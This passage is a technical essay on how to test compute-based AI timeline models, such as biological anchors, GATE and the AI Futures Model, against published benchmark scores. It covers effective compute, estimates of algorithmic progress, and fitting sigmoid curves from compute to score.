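# Predicting benchmark scores from training compute to test AI timeline models

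## What compute-based timeline models predict, and what is observed

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, such as taking over all of a company's programming. It assumes that what an AI system can do depends largely on how much computation developers use to train it. The forecaster estimates how much computation the milestone requires, projects how much developers will be able to use each year, and predicts that the milestone will arrive in the first year the available computation exceeds the requirement. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, noted in 2022 that the best-known of these forecasts had, at least anecdotally, already informed work on AI governance.

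Most of the predicted arrival dates are years away, so waiting for them is a poor way to test the forecasts. Developers publish benchmark scores for new systems every month, but the timeline models predict dates and amounts of compute. To compare a forecast with these scores, we first have to work out what scores it implies.

### Computation and effective compute

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on how these forecasts have fared. Forecasters compare amounts of computation in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's.

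Raw FLOP understate progress because researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from less computation. Forecasters therefore multiply training compute by a factor for better algorithms and call the product effective compute. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software. The algorithmic factor is hard to measure, which makes every later step in the calculation uncertain too.

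### Four models and their outputs

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, using 2020 algorithms. Cotra had no such system to measure, so she based her estimates on six biological anchors. One is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, which after adjustments gives a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. Another is all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave the most weight, 30%, to a neural network that runs on roughly ten times the brain's computation and learns from tasks lasting hours or days, and she assigned 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. She then used projections of chip prices, spending and algorithms to convert the computation requirement into dates.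 Epoch AI summarizes the result as an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux" when she released the draft.

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution over requirements and added feedback, in which AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up the rest. In his model, the effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. He focused mainly on the gap between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated this gap at four orders of magnitude of effective compute, with one to eight plausible, and the median time to cross it in his simulations is about three years.

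Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places similar machinery inside a model of the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research (a $30,000 H100 chip supplies roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so one chip at full speed would need about three years for GPT-3's training), effective compute then fixes the share of labour tasks AI can perform, and the extra output pays for more investment. The step from compute to tasks is explicit. If full automation needs T effective FLOP, and automation starts to rise Δ orders of magnitude earlier, then between those two points the automated share is

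f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ) / Δ

where C is the effective compute of the largest training run, stretched somewhat by extra computation at the time of use, and f₀ is the share automated today. Epoch AI sets f₀ by matching the current share of GDP that goes on computing. No test score enters.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its compute requirement on a measured trend instead of on the brain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. The modellers guess the time horizon at which AI could replace a project's whole coding staff (an "automated coder"), then extrapolate the trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it. Later stages of the model cover AI that does all AI research and then superintelligence.

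The models' central dates range from 2032 to 2052. Cotra's median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and Davidson's for AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks is 2043. The AI Futures Project reports that *GATE* with median parameters gives 2034 for artificial general intelligence, and that its own AI Futures Model gives 2032 for the automated coder. Some of the spread arises because these are different milestones. The predecessor of the AI Futures Model had put a similar coding milestone in 2027 or 2028, and the modellers attribute more of the three-to-five-year shift to better modelling of automated research than to new empirical evidence.

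All four models produce a path of effective compute and a date at which it crosses a threshold. Epoch AI had already reduced the idea to a single inequality in a simpler 2023 forecast, under which transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year that algorithmic progress × investment × FLOP per dollar exceeds the requirement. Some models also produce economic series. Davidson lists what his framework can predict, including AI that could add $10 trillion a year to GDP or automate 30% of research and development, and what it cannot, such as AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. Neither list includes a percentage score on a named test.

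### What counts as evidence for them

These models can take into account that transformative AI has not arrived yet. If 10²³ FLOP, about what the game-playing system AlphaStar took, were enough to build it, some company would presumably have done so already. Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to roughly zero and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ on a sliding scale. That removed about 30% of the probability in her brain-lifetime anchor, about 10% in one of the neural-network anchors and very little in the others. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in 2023 for runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP. This reasoning is sound, but it only rules out or reduces the probability of the lowest requirements. It cannot distinguish a requirement of 10³² FLOP from one of 10³⁷ until training runs get near 10³².

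The models' inputs can also be checked. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's work with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson had effective compute growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while Epoch AI's figures imply a factor of 10.7. They were fairly close on spending and chip prices but far off on algorithmic progress, which they assumed would be 30% a year, compared with 200% in the later data. With the newer figures, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

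Checking forecasts of spending and chips is very useful, but it tests only the supply side. A forecaster could get both right and still be wrong by ten orders of magnitude about how much compute the milestone needs. To learn about that requirement before the milestone arrives, we have to look at what AI systems can do in the meantime, and the models predict little about this. The closest prediction in Cotra's report is that the AI systems of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. She reasonably found this not obviously inconsistent with the facts, but developers don't publish scores that compare their systems with bees.

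Developers and evaluators do publish benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. In ImageNet, for example, a system sorts photographs into categories and is scored on how many it gets right. A result consists of an AI model, a benchmark, a score and a date. The score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and token budget with which the tester runs the model. This matters a good deal for a theory based on training compute. In an illustrative calculation in *GATE*, letting a model use 100 times as much computation on a task helps as much as training it with ten times more effective compute.

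The AI Futures Model is a partial exception, because a new METR time horizon, unlike a new mathematics or biology score, is direct evidence about the trend the model uses.

### From a hypothesis to a published score

Five steps connect a timeline hypothesis to a published score. The example below uses growth rates from the Crox comparison and an invented benchmark.

1. Hypothesis. Under "long timelines" effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, and under "short timelines" it grows 10.7 times.
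2. Effective compute at the date of the score. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ in 2020, five years of growth give about 6 × 10²⁵ under long timelines and 1.4 × 10²⁸ under short ones, a difference of 2.4 orders of magnitude.
3. Capability. Something has to express what a system with that much effective compute can do. One candidate is loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on that token; at 25% the loss is 1.39.
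4. Expected score. A curve turns capability into a percentage on this particular benchmark.
5. Probability of the observed score. Real systems land above or below the curve, so the forecaster has to say how likely each distance from it is.

The curve in the fourth step is usually a sigmoid, which is S-shaped and levels off at both ends, because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The standard form is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 50% at x = 0 and 88% at x = 2. Its inverse, the logit, is ln(y/(1 − y)), and it converts a score y back into a number that has no upper or lower limit. Suppose that on the invented benchmark the logit rises by 0.8 for each order of magnitude of effective compute and is zero at 10²⁷. The expected score is then 27% under long timelines and 71% under short ones.

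Now suppose a developer reports a score of 80% or more. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. If the curve were exact, both likelihoods would be zero, since neither hypothesis predicts a score that high. Assume instead that scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 1.85 logits, which is wide enough that a score of 28% or 94% would be unsurprising when 71% is expected. The probability of 80% or more is then 0.4 under short timelines and 0.1 under long ones, so the likelihood ratio of short to long timelines is 0.4/0.1 = 4.

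The ratio is the factor by which the observation should change a person's odds on short timelines, whatever those odds were before. Someone who had put short timelines at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, multiplies those odds by 4 and gets 4 to 3, or 57%. If the score had been below 80%, the ratio would have been 0.6/0.9, about 0.67, and the same person would have dropped to 18%. The 0.4 is the probability of a score of 80% or higher if timelines are short, not the probability that timelines are short.

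In this example the hypotheses differ at the second step, over how much effective compute exists. Hypotheses can also match on that and differ on how much is required. Take the *GATE* formula with 5% of tasks automated today, a gap of four orders of magnitude and a largest training run of 10²⁸ effective FLOP. If full automation needs 10³⁰, AI should already be able to do a little over half of all tasks. If it needs 10³⁶, the share should still be 5%. A benchmark score could in principle distinguish these cases, but only because the formula links partial progress to the final requirement. Cotra's anchors include no such link. The brain-lifetime and evolution anchors give requirements thirteen orders of magnitude apart, but they don't imply different scores for a system trained this year. A score therefore cannot favour either anchor without a further assumption linking scores to the final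 requirement.

In practice, forecasters often combine the third and fourth steps, using a function that takes effective compute and gives an expected score. This function and its error make up the compute-to-score mapping, and the mapping error is the difference between a system's predicted and actual scores. None of the four models includes a mapping for benchmarks in general. The values 0.8, 10²⁷ and 1.85 above were made up, and the ratio of 4 depends on all three. A wider error would move the ratio towards 1, and a mapping that consistently predicted scores too low would overstate the support for short timelines. The test therefore needs estimates of the size and bias of the mapping error.

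## Turning training compute into effective compute

As a formula, effective compute is

E = C × A

where C is training compute in FLOP and A is the algorithmic multiplier, meaning how many times more compute the developer would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms of some reference year. If algorithms improve by a constant factor g each year, A equals gᵗ after t years. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, two years after the reference year, has 9 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP if g is 3 and 2.6 × 10²⁸ if g is 16. Researchers have published both of those values for g, and others well outside that range.

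### Estimating training compute

A language model's training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an informal forum estimate, gives 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-R1-0528, which puts C at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

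Outsiders can do this for models whose developers release them openly, but most leading companies no longer disclose N, D or C. For this reason, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) replaced compute with release dates as an input to its final forecasts.

Epoch AI fills the gap with outside estimates, such as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. It compared these with a simple trend starting from GPT-3, which it puts at 3 × 10²³. Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ by GPT-4's release and 4 × 10²⁵ by Gemini Ultra's, while growth of 5x a year gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. All four numbers are within a factor of two of the estimates. However, a forecaster who uses the trend to fill in missing values can no longer tell whether scores depend on compute or just rise over time, because the filled-in values depend only on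 release date.

Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, are still uncertain. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. The forum estimate is 100 to 200 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1-0528, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

C normally covers only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, with the rest going to final training runs and serving users. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's C also excludes the large model's compute, which makes the smaller model look remarkably efficient.

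### Correcting for overtraining

Two models with the same training compute C can differ in performance, because a developer can use it to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Developers often choose a smaller model and more tokens than the split that gives the lowest loss, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model is "overtrained", and its raw FLOP count overstates how good it is.

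Pimpale and colleagues convert each overtrained model to its compute-optimal equivalent. They use a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = L₀ + p/N^α + q/D^β

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too few tokens. The constants p, q, α and β come from fitting the formula to real training runs. The conversion takes three steps:

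1. Put the model's actual N and D into the formula to get its loss.
2. Find the pair N* and D* that reaches the same loss with the least compute. If the two penalties add up to l, the cheapest way to get there has a parameter penalty of lβ/(α+β) and a token penalty of lα/(α+β).
3. Use 6 × N* × D* in place of C.

Suppose for simplicity that α and β are both one third. The parameter and token penalties of a compute-optimal model are then equal. Training a model a tenth of the size on ten times the tokens uses the same FLOP, but it multiplies the parameter penalty by 2.15 and the token penalty by 0.46, so their sum rises by 31%. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with a fifth of the compute. The correction in this example is therefore 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is more than a year of growth in training compute at the rates Epoch AI measured.

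The correction depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is sparse, meaning it activates only some of its parameters for each token, and sparse models have a different optimum. The forum estimate raises its effective compute by about 2x for sparsity and lowers it by perhaps 2x for overtraining, which reduces GPT-4.5's advantage from 100–200x to 70–140x. These adjustments are guesses, but they affect the result much less than the choice of algorithmic multiplier does.

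### Estimating the algorithmic multiplier

Observing A directly would require training a model with old algorithms at modern scale, which would be very expensive and produce a bad model. Researchers instead estimate A from existing models.

Many forecasters have used an estimate from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which found that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. This rate describes past progress and leaves out everything developers do after pretraining.

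A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first placed 179 models on one capability scale, derived from scores on 38 benchmarks, on which GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln C + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they looked within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes built with the same methods, so any difference in capability should come from compute alone. This gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability with exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x, less compute each year.

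The 6x estimate has a range of 1x to 50x. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from twelve models and appears in the exponent. If the growth in b is held at 0.297, a k of 0.20 (the Llama 2 value) gives 4.4x and a k of 0.12 (the Llama 3.1 value) gives 12x. The full calculation for Llama 3.1 gives 20x, because a lower k also raises the estimated growth in b. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

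They also tried several other methods, and the results varied a lot. Every row in the table below except the first and last is theirs.

| Method | Saving per year | Range | Saving after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models only, 2012–2023 | 3x | | 9x |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7x | 1.1–6.5x | 7x |
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6x | 1–50x | 36x |
| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9x | 3–40x | 81x |
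| One regression on compute and release date | 20x | 7–40x | 400x |
| Cheapest model at a fixed capability | 10x (median) | 2–400x | 100x |
| Cheapest model at a fixed capability, 2023–2025, different index | 16x (median), 60x (weighted mean) | 2–30,000x | 256x, 3,600x |

The 2.7x figure is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to all models attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from algorithms. The regression on compute and release date also has trouble separating the two effects, and its estimate is 20x.

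Every method that uses the equation above also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to check this. If a new method raised k from 0.16 to 0.18, the saving would be 1.7x at two orders of magnitude above the point where the old and new lines cross, and 4.6x at six orders of magnitude above it. A multiplier estimated from small models could then be badly wrong for large ones.

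### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The last two rows of the table measure catch-up. The analyst picks a capability level, finds the first model to reach it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of the line through those models is the rate of progress. The bottom row uses Epoch AI's compute figures and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the compute, which corresponds to a fall in required compute of about 40x a year.

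Catch-up is easy to measure, but timeline models depend on how much further the best models would get if algorithms improved and compute stayed the same. There are good reasons to expect catch-up to be faster than this frontier progress. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and knows in advance that the target is reachable. Benchmark questions have also had more time to enter later models' training data, deliberately or not, and reasoning models replace some training compute with compute at the time of use. But if returns to extra compute diminish rapidly at the frontier, better algorithms could be worth more there than we would estimate from catch-up data.

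The estimate also depends heavily on which model reached a given score first. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with around 5x less training compute. xAI probably used a lot of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, but Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could read the gap as progress of 5¹²x, or about 244 million x, a year. Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B also have a reputation for using compute inefficiently. Dropping them from the calculation in the bottom row lowers the weighted mean from about 60x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x, so a few inefficient models don't explain the whole result.

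The evidence favours a rate above 3x once post-training counts, but it does not settle whether the frontier rate is nearer 5x or 20x.

The choice of rate strongly affects predicted scores. After two years, 3x a year gives a multiplier of 9 and 16x a year gives 256, a difference of 28x or 1.45 orders of magnitude. On a benchmark whose logit rises by 0.8 per order of magnitude, a forecaster using the lower rate might expect 50% where one using the higher rate expects 76%. After five years the difference is 3.6 orders of magnitude, larger than the 2.4 between the "short" and "long" timelines in the earlier worked example.

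Some of this error cancels if the forecaster fits the curve with the same multiplier. Suppose the logit has risen by 1 a year while training compute grew 4x a year. If algorithmic progress contributes another 3x a year, effective compute has grown by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, and the fitted slope is 0.93 per order of magnitude. If it contributes 16x, effective compute has grown by 1.81 orders of magnitude a year, and the slope is 0.55. Both fits predict another rise of 1 next year if these trends continue, but their predictions differ if compute departs from its trend. If training compute stops growing while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the first fit predicts a rise of 0.44 and the second 0.67. A wrong multiplier therefore does the most damage when compute departs from its trend, which is also when a compute-based forecast should be more useful than extrapolating past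 scores.

### Effective compute needs a capability measure

Effective compute has a definite value only once the forecaster picks a measure of performance, because the definition of A relies on models reaching "the same result." A new training method might reduce the compute needed by 10x for mathematics problems and 2x for recalling facts, which would give a model two different amounts of effective compute. Ho and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in their data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images.

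Loss is one possible measure, and it gives a clean multiplier for pretraining, but it misses improvements that raise benchmark scores without making the model better at predicting ordinary text. An index built from benchmarks includes those improvements. It also creates a circularity, which is easiest to see in the algebra. Let b₀ be the quality of algorithms in the reference year. A model's effective compute E is the amount that would give its capability with those old algorithms, so

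k × ln E + b₀ = capability, and therefore ln E = (capability − b₀) / k

The model's effective compute no longer depends on its actual training compute. It is the model's capability score in different units, and that score came from benchmarks. Using it to predict the model's results on those same benchmarks mostly reproduces the results used to calculate it.

The forecaster can avoid this circularity by estimating a yearly rate g from older models, multiplying it by the new model's training compute, and writing down the expected score before seeing the real one. Leaving the target benchmark out of the index also helps. Pimpale and colleagues did this when they tested a capability measure of this type, and they fitted the measure only to the data available at each point in time. A prediction that relies on a yearly rate carries all the uncertainty in g, whereas the circular version looks more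 accurate than it is.

### Reinforcement learning and the GPT-5 problem

Developers train a model in stages, which the single number C does not distinguish: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which increasingly means reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Pimpale and colleagues count only pretraining, which was a reasonable simplification when, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models took 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training.

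Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining by roughly 10x and keep the same performance. For example, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training would match $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind. C falls by about 10x while capability stays the same, so A has to rise by about 10x in a single jump.

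Earlier GPT generations each used around 100 times more training compute than the last, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and scaling up the new post-training on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time, data and experiments than the company had. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still projected to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

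GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the capability scale, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. With k at 0.168, that gap corresponds to 28x more effective compute. The two releases were a little over five months apart, and algorithmic progress of 6x a year gives only 2.2x in that time. Even if GPT-5 had used as much training compute as GPT-4.5, the forecast for it would have been about 2.22, which is too low by roughly nine months of progress at the frontier. Algorithms did not improve 28x in those five months, because GPT-4.5 did not use the reasoning techniques that OpenAI had already used in o1, an earlier release.

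Pretraining compute still matters. tmychow drew a line through the scores of eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. Ten times more pretraining improved scores about as much as one would expect, but post-training improved them more for less money.

Several timeline models track the largest training run, but the best-scoring model can use much less compute. Epoch AI notes that the largest runs had been growing 5x a year, yet most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3x its training compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown about 56x over that period. A forecaster who assigned the largest run's compute to the best-scoring model would overestimate its compute by more than a factor of ten, even before applying the algorithmic multiplier.

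### Adding RL and inference compute to the scale

The obvious repair is to give RL compute its own term. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the best evidence on what that term might look like. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 problems, and measured the share of attempts at these that succeeded. The pass rate R followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of RL compute:

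R − R₀ = (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C_RL)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. With B equal to 2, close to the value they found for their best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results stayed close to the prediction.

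That is an impressive result for a single training run, but it doesn't provide an exchange rate between RL and pretraining. The equation holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The ceiling also depends on the training method and the model. In one comparison, doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. No finite compute multiplier can describe that difference, because no amount of compute would get the lower-precision method to a pass rate of 0.55, which the other method can reach. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues leave a law covering pretraining, model size and RL together to future work.

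RL's share of training compute has been changing quickly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and OpenAI increased RL compute more than 10x between o1 and o3. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing 10x every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it in eight months, and tripling post-training compute from there would double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected in 2025 that growth at this rate could not last much more than another year, and that total training compute would start rising again. A multiplier fitted while RL was a small share of training compute would include a large gain that developers can get only once.

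Inference compute, which a model uses while answering, raises a different difficulty because it isn't a property of the trained model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off. If the forecaster leaves inference out of the formula, the same model has two values of effective compute, depending on whether reasoning is on. *GATE* assumes an exchange rate between inference and training compute, but the real rate probably varies by task, since longer reasoning helps more with a proof than with recalling a date. It is safer to fix the reasoning setting and token budget first, estimate the multiplier from results under those conditions, and predict only scores obtained in the same way.

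## Fitting benchmark scores to compute, directly and through loss

A forecaster can turn a model's training compute into an expected benchmark score in two ways. The simpler way is to fit one curve to models whose compute and scores are known. The other is to fit two curves, one from compute to loss and another from loss to score. Both work fairly well for a developer predicting the next model in its own series. Testing a timeline model requires an outsider to predict another company's model a few years ahead, which is harder.

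### The direct fit

The usual direct fit is

score = floor + range × sigmoid(a + b × log₁₀C)

where C is training compute, raw or effective. The floor is the score of a model that only guesses, which is 25% on a test with four options per question and about 0% on a test where the model has to write out the answer. The range is the distance from the floor up to the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. The ceiling may be below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys are wrong. The slope b is the steepness of the rise, in logits per order of magnitude of compute. The constant a moves the curve sideways, so that a model gets halfway from floor to ceiling at log₁₀C = −a/b.

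Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25% from guessing and a ceiling of 100%, and that b is 2 and a is −50. The curve gives 34% at 10²⁴ FLOP, 62.5% at 10²⁵ (the halfway point) and 91% at 10²⁶. Going from 10% to 90% of the range between floor and ceiling always takes 4.4/b orders of magnitude of compute. That is 2.2 here, and 5.5 for the invented benchmark in the earlier worked example, which had a slope of 0.8.

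### Average models and the best models

Models with the same compute get different scores, so the forecaster has to decide which of them the curve should describe. An ordinary least-squares fit roughly describes the average model. But the scores people cite as evidence about timelines mostly come from the best models. If a forecaster compares the best score of the month with a curve for the average model, progress will look ahead of schedule even when nothing unusual has happened.

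This bias grows with the number of models. If the average model at some level of compute scores 50%, and scores scatter around that average with a standard deviation of half a logit, the best of 50 models will score about 75% and the best of 200 about 80%. That difference comes entirely from the number of models and reflects no new discoveries.

A fit to the highest score at each level of compute would therefore reflect the number of attempts as well as progress, and it would be sensitive to outliers. For example, one fine-tuned version of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 48% on hard mathematics problems. The next best model built on the same base scored 36% and 8%.

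For these reasons, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted the direct formula to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with a given compute exceed. To do this, they weighted errors unequally. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total that the fit minimises, while a model one point below adds 0.02, so the best-fitting curve leaves about 2% of models above it.

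Their main data are thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. Most are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of base models. C is the raw pretraining compute of the base model, with no algorithmic multiplier and no allowance for post-training. For a base model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves fitted to all the data give these 98th-percentile scores:

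| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge across many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | reasoning over long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% |

### How well the curves carried over in time

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, the third quarter of 2024, the fourth quarter of 2024, and the first quarter of 2025. They fitted curves to each of the first three periods and tested them on the next. If a curve is right, 98% of the next period's models should score below it. They grouped the models into bins by compute and measured how far the share below the curve in each bin differed from 98%.

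Averaged over the six benchmarks and three splits, the sigmoid's predictions were off by 2.2 percentage points. The error was 3.6 points for a single horizontal line that ignores compute, 2.8 for separate constants for each bin, and 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve. The extra flexibility therefore did not improve predictions for new models.

These figures are shares of models, not points on a benchmark, so 2.2 is not the width of a prediction error. They also barely penalise a curve for being too high. A line drawn at 100% for every level of compute would have all the models below it and miss by only 2 points, slightly better than the sigmoid, while being useless for prediction. The unequal penalties do count against a curve that is too high, and by that measure the sigmoid's error on new models was 21% lower than the horizontal line's. Using compute clearly improves the predictions,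 but only moderately.

On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR), the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the target. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models beat the curve, most clearly in the earliest split. Because C is raw compute, methods that raise scores without more pretraining compute shift the curve over time. The curve shifted for mathematics but mostly not for the knowledge-heavy benchmarks, which is a problem for applying one algorithmic multiplier to every test.

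The stability on the other four offers limited reassurance because the periods are so close together. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by 3x a year, a quarter's progress is equivalent to 0.12 orders of magnitude more compute. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.8, that raises a score of 50% to about 52%. Even 16x a year would raise it only to 56%. The same base models also recur across periods. Each of the four periods includes at least 113 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, so the test partly measures whether people got better at fine-tuning that model.

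Zhang and colleagues ran a longer, more convincing check on the same six benchmarks, using about 2,400 more open-weight models. These were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and included new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The leaderboard curves still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exception was again mathematics, where the improvement came mainly among models with a lot of compute. The new training methods may help large models more, or small models may have been on the flat part of the curve, where a large sideways shift adds only a few points.

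For models of 13 billion parameters, they estimate that the 98th-percentile score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better methods don't account for all of this, because models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and training it on 20 trillion takes ten times as much.

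All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, while the scores that matter most for timelines usually come from closed ones. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to Epoch AI's results on the hardest part of GPQA for closed models with known compute, and the sigmoid was again close to the more flexible curve. This supports the sigmoid shape but doesn't test whether the curve stays the same.

A 98th-percentile curve is also not enough to calculate the likelihoods that a timeline test needs, because it gives only one point of the distribution of scores at each level of compute. To estimate the probability of a score of 80% or more, a forecaster needs the rest of the distribution, or several such curves at different percentiles. A leading company's flagship model is not a random draw from everyone's fine-tunes, so its chance of beating the curve is presumably well above 2%.

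### Why early scores do not fix the ceiling

Zhang and colleagues checked their quarterly predictions only where the compute of the old and new models overlapped, to avoid extrapolating. A timeline test often has to extrapolate, because the hypotheses' predictions differ most for models with more effective compute than any existing one.

Extrapolating a sigmoid is risky because its lower part contains almost no information about its ceiling. Both curves below have a floor of zero and a slope of 2 logits per order of magnitude.

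| Training compute (FLOP) | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 10²⁶ | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 10²⁵·⁷⁴⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10²⁴·⁵ | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 12% | 11% |
| 10²⁶ | 50% | 37% |
| 10²⁷ | 88% | 55% |

A forecaster with data on models up to 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP could fit either curve. Distinguishing the curves by two standard errors, using one model's score at that level, would require a benchmark of roughly 80,000 questions. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the predictions differ by 33 percentage points. A score of 75% at that level would be below the first curve's prediction but above the second curve's maximum.

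The algebra explains why. When x is well below zero, sigmoid(x) is almost the same as eˣ. Far below the midpoint, and with a floor of zero, the formula therefore reduces to

score ≈ range × eᵃ × e^(b log₁₀C)

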